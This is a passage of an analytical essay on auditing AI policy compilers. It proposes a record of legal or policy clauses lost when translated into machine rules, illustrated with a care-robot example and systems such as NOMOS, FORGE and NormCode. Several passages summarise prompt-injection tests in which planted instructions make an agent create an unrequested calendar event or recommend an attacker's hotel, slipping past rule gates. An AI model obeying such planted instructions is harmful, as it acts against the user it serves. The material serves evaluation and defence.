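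Citron could match Colorado's errors to particular laws because each wrong rule appeared in a decision table. This may be harder with newer systems. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If a system has no decision table, reviewers can still test its decisions, but they may have no written rule to compare with the statute.

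## What an outside auditor needs to be given

Colorado's programmers wrote notes about the rules they corrected, and Citron later used those notes to work out what had gone wrong. An auditor needs this kind of information before a system starts making decisions. A record of dropped constructs can supply it by listing every part of the written norm and what each compilation step did to it.

### The record, field by field

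The format below is a proposal, not an existing standard. The example is the care robot's 2-minute deadline.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Number and wording in the source | 1a, "within 2 minutes" |
| Construct | The part of the norm affected | Deadline |
| Step | Source and target language | Structured rules to logic without a clock |
| Outcome | Kept, approximated, annotated only or dropped | Dropped |
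| Direction | Weakening, tightening or both | Weakening |
| Reason | Forced by the target language, or an error | Forced: the formulas have no times |
| Scenario | A situation with both verdicts | Call 3 hours after a fall: the rule reports a violation, the formula doesn't |
| Safeguard | Anything that makes up for the loss | A timer that alerts the nurse |
| Decision | Who accepted or rejected the loss, and when | Care home manager, with the date |

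"Approximated" means the compiled version gives the right verdict in only some situations. "Annotated only" means the construct is still in the file but doesn't affect any verdict, like the override labels in the university-policy pipeline.

The scenario is probably the most important field because it gives the auditor a test to run. A note such as "timing simplified" could describe a delay of one second or three hours.

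As in the scenario suite, a refusal here ends the duty to call but still allows a call. With the faulty gate, the record for the whole chain contains seven losses:

| No. | Construct | Step | Outcome | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Good reason" (3a) | Prose to structured rules | Approximated | Both | Forced |
| 2 | 2-minute deadline (1a) | Structured rules to logic | Dropped | Weakening | Forced |
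| 3 | Duty to alert the nurse (2) | Structured rules to logic | Annotated only | Weakening | Forced |
| 4 | "At once" (2) | Structured rules to logic | Dropped | Weakening | Forced |
| 5 | Duty to call (1a) | Logic to gate | Dropped | Weakening | Forced |
| 6 | Exception for a refusal (1a) | Logic to gate | Approximated | Tightening | Error |
| 7 | Head injury cancels a refusal (1b) | Logic to gate | Dropped | Tightening | Error |

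The care home then has to decide what to do about each one:

| No. | Scenario | Safeguard | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The resident is choking and the robot stays outside | The robot asks staff about any reason not on the list | Accepted |
| 2 | The robot calls 3 hours after a fall | Timer | Accepted |
| 3 | The robot neither calls nor alerts the nurse | Timer | Accepted |
| 4 | The robot alerts the nurse an hour late | Timer | Accepted |
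| 5 | The robot stands still after a fall | None | Rejected |
| 6 | The resident refuses, and the gate blocks a call | None | Rejected |
| 7 | The resident refuses after a head injury, and the gate blocks the call | None | Rejected |

The timer alerts the nurse if the robot has a duty to call and doesn't do so within 2 minutes. This restores clause 2, but it can't replace the duty to call, because the nurse hears about the fall only after the deadline. The care home therefore rejects loss 5 and asks for a component that starts the call. Losses 6 and 7 are compiler errors, and deleting the rule that blocks calls would fix both.

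A safeguard needs its own trace links and tests. If the timer relies on the same camera as the robot and the camera misses a fall, neither the timer nor the robot will react. The scenario suite therefore has to run on the gate and the timer together.

The record should also list the constructs that survived, such as the permission to enter after a fall, and mark each one "kept", because without an entry the auditor has no claim to test.

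The person who accepts a loss should have authority to change the norm. A care home can change its own policy, but an official can't waive part of a statute. Nobody in Colorado's benefits office, for example, could lawfully have accepted the income limit for cancer patients. A loss from a statute is acceptable only if a safeguard restores the result the law requires.

### What developers publish now

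Yu and colleagues' compiler, NOMOS, comes closest to producing such a record automatically. It issues a report of every candidate rule it repaired or rejected. The printed entry for the authentication rule gives the blocking condition, the two tools the compiler removed, the source clause and the reason for the repair. The entry has no scenario, but an engineer could easily write one from the other fields.

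The report covers only changes to candidate rules. If the language model never produces a candidate for a clause, there is nothing to repair or reject, and the clause is "silently unenforced", as Yu and colleagues put it.

The paper describes some changes of meaning separately from the compiler's report. It acknowledges, for example, that the automatic repair in the Slack test doesn't preserve meaning exactly. The broader condition checks every target of an action and has no exemption for people who already appear in the account's transaction history.

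They also list three rules whose conditions don't match their clauses. One comes from a travel assistant's policy, which allows a calendar event only if the account holder requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checks only whether the user asked for some change. In one test, the user asked the assistant to send an email, but a planted instruction made it create a calendar event about booking a hotel room, and the rule allowed the event. The proposed record would classify this rule as an approximation that weakens the clause, and would count it as an error because another condition in the same vocabulary would have blocked the event.

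Palumbo and colleagues, who developed FORGE, disclose a clause that their rules leave out altogether. The airline and shop policies in their benchmark both tell the agent to make at most one tool call at a time. FORGE's rules don't enforce this, and the benchmark doesn't score it. Palumbo and colleagues measured how often agents made several calls in one turn:

| Domain | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
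|---|---|---|
| Airline | 34.5% of tool-call turns | 34.0% |
| Shop | 20.6% | 20.4% |

This disclosure is valuable because it names the clause and shows how often agents break it. But the account of the gap doesn't explain why the rule is missing, so an auditor can't tell whether FORGE is unable to express it or nobody wrote it.

Many of these turns may have been harmless, for example if the agent looked up two flights at once. But in eight shop attempts without FORGE, the agent changed an order's items and then its address in a single batch, although the policy forbids changing the address after the items. Six of the eight still got full marks.

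*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a more general approach. It presents a language for planning work that a language model carries out in several steps. The paper lists what the compiler does and doesn't guarantee, and summarises the difference as "compilation validates structure, not intent". For example, the compiler guarantees that every step has a unique number, a valid type and the resources it needs, but not that the plan will achieve its goal.

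That list is honest, but it is the same for every plan and doesn't identify specific clauses. The description of the LegalRuleML bridge is more specific because it lists constructs that the translator doesn't support. An auditor can search a norm for them and predict some of the losses.

Guan and colleagues also claim that no information is lost between NormCode's formats. That claim doesn't cover the translation from ordinary prose into the first format, which they call the most fragile part of the compiler. NormCode has no explicit notation for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. "The robot may enter" and "the robot must enter" would therefore differ only in the wording kept in the plan, and a language model would have to interpret that wording correctly at each step.

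NormCode records the inputs and outputs of every step, which helps an auditor find out why a run went wrong. But if a clause was lost before the plan existed, even complete logs may contain no trace of it.

### Repeating the checks

An auditor needs the compiled rules themselves, because running the compiler again may produce different ones. Yu and colleagues compiled their travel policy more than once with the same language model. One version contained the weak calendar rule, and another contained a rule that would have blocked the planted event.

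The auditor also needs the code that decides whether each condition is true, which Yu and colleagues withhold, because some errors can't be found by reading the rules alone. For example, one condition blocks an action if the user didn't name its target. In some tests, it treated a file as named because the file's number also appeared in the user's request, where it only numbered an item in a list. Another condition checks whether the user asked for a change, and it failed to recognise "add an event" as such a request.

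Some compiled rules use a language model. In one of FORGE's case studies, a rule uses one to check whether a message reveals why someone is unavailable. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can miss such a reason. To repeat this check, an auditor needs the exact question given to the model, the model's version, and an estimate of how often the model is wrong.

An auditor also needs to know which versions of the tests were used. Yu and colleagues identify the exact version of one benchmark, but they didn't record which company's servers ran a second agent model in some runs. Palumbo and colleagues changed the simulated customer's instructions so that it wouldn't end conversations too early. They made the same change with and without FORGE, so their comparison is fair, but an auditor who used the original instructions could get different success rates.

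The scenario suite should come with its expected verdicts and the interpretation behind them. Some scenarios must stay hidden from the developer. Ideally, the auditor writes these after reading the policy but before seeing the compiled rules, so that the rules don't influence the auditor's reading of the policy.

For each proof, the auditor needs the exact theorem, its assumptions and the version of the code it covers. FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the rules forbid it. This guarantee assumes that every relevant action passes through FORGE and that the facts FORGE receives are accurate. It doesn't cover ordinary text. In one security test, an agent followed a planted instruction to recommend an attacker's hotel in its reply. The agent didn't need a tool to do this, so FORGE had no action to block.

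Developers differ in how much of this they release. Palumbo and colleagues have published FORGE and the complete rules from their evaluation. Yu and colleagues provide their policies, compiled rules, compilation reports and hand-written checker, but not the compiler or the gate.

Mowbray and colleagues want governments to publish coded legislation under open licences and keep it separate from the code for any particular service. They mainly want community legal centres and other free advisers to be able to use the rules. The separation would also help auditors, who wouldn't have to search a whole benefits system for the parts that express the statute.

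### Precedents from aviation and safety engineering

Aircraft developers already have a method for deciding how far to trust a tool. RTCA's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2011), known as DO-330, covers programs, including compilers, that help create, transform or test other programs. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, says that developers have to qualify a tool if they use it to meet a requirement of DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, and don't verify its output.

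Tool qualification is stricter when the tool and the software could do more damage. Level A software could cause a catastrophe if it failed, and level 1 is the strictest level of tool qualification.

| Possible fault in the tool | Software A | Software B | Software C | Software D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adds an error to the software | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| It misses an error, and developers rely on it to skip other checks | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 |

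A policy compiler belongs in the top row because it can put a wrong rule into the gate. A program that compares the compiled rules with the structured rules belongs in the bottom row if people rely on it instead of reviewing the rules themselves. For the most critical software, a checking tool faces a much lower standard than a compiler whose output nobody verifies. This favours translation validation for rules written by language models, because the model itself would be very hard to qualify at level 1 and a small checking program is a more realistic candidate.

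DO-178C also sets a general standard, quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, that a qualified tool should provide at least as much confidence as the process it replaces. If a language model replaces a lawyer who compared every rule with its clause, the developer would have to show that the model catches at least as many errors.

DO-330 can be used outside aviation, but it can't be applied to care robots or benefit systems as it stands. AdaCore, another toolmaker, explains that each field has to set its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification and at which level. For example, a regulator of care robots would have to decide whether a missed fall belongs in the most serious category.

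An assurance case could bring the evidence together. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, or has some other property, in a particular setting. Engineers break a main claim into smaller ones and link each to evidence. For the care robot, part of the case might look like this:

- **Main claim:** The robot follows the care home's policy, apart from the losses that the home has accepted.
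- **Every construct has an entry in the record.** The evidence is an independent breakdown of the policy.
- **Every construct marked "kept" still affects the right verdicts.** The evidence is a proof where one exists, and scenario tests elsewhere.
- **Every accepted loss has a working safeguard.** The evidence includes tests in which the robot fails to call and the timer alerts the nurse.

This structure can reveal gaps that an auditor might miss when reading separate documents. For instance, a refinement proof might support the claim about kept constructs, but it is no evidence that the timer works.

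### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation, although this duty doesn't apply yet. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, and signed and dated test reports.

The decision to replace "good reason" with a fixed list could count as a design choice. But Annex IV doesn't require a list of the norms a system is supposed to follow or the clauses it leaves out. A provider could probably comply without mentioning that a compilation step had removed a deadline.

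Guan and colleagues present NormCode partly as a response to the Act's traceability requirements. The Act's logging rule concerns events that occur while a system runs. An auditor could learn from the care robot's log that it didn't call for help, but not that the compiler had removed its duty to do so.

Some systems that lose part of a written norm when it is translated into machine rules may fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act classifies AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Under Recital 12, however, the definition of AI shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so Colorado's decision tables would probably not qualify as AI.

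The documentation is also meant for regulators and the bodies that certify products, so a legal aid group that wanted to check a benefits system couldn't use this duty to demand a copy.

### Losses that the developer didn't notice

Developers can list only the losses they know about, so the record may omit the most dangerous ones. A neat document could also make everyone overconfident.

An auditor can find omissions more easily if the record starts from the written norm instead of the compiler's output. Someone who didn't build the compiler divides the policy into constructs, and the developer has to fill in an entry for each. If the compiler skipped a clause, its row is empty.

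Software can also record many of the forced losses. If the target language has no clock, every deadline is lost at that step, even if the developer didn't notice. The developer would then have to explain any deadline marked "kept".

Errors in rules that look correct are harder to find. Here the auditor can estimate how many remain by searching independently. Suppose the developer finds 12 losses and the auditor finds 10, of which 8 are the same. The auditor has found 8 of the developer's 12, or two-thirds. If the auditor finds two-thirds of all losses, the total is about

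10 ÷ (8/12) = 15

Together they have found 14, so about one is probably still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations.

The estimate will be too low if the developer and the auditor overlook the same kinds of loss. Yu and colleagues' compiled and hand-written rules, for example, shared a gap on basic-economy tickets. The auditor should therefore use a different method from the developer, such as writing scenarios instead of reading rules. Even then, the record can't show that no losses remain.

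### Records that nobody reads

A policy with hundreds of clauses and three compilation steps could produce thousands of entries. The people responsible might sign them without reading them, which has happened with safety documents before. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

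Much of the record's length is avoidable. If a rule language has no clock, one entry can explain the loss and list all the deadlines it affects. Duplicate entries can also be merged. A reader could then start with the losses that weaken a norm and have no safeguard. In the care-robot record, the only such loss is the missing duty to call.

The scenarios are useful even if few people read the rest, because software can run them whenever the rules change. If the verdict changes for an entry marked "kept", the developer has to investigate before releasing the new version.

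Decisions to accept a loss still need a person's attention. One way to get it is to show the decision-maker the scenario instead of the technical description. A care home manager might sign a form stating that "temporal constraints are not represented in the target logic", but would probably ask questions if told that the robot can wait three hours before calling for help.
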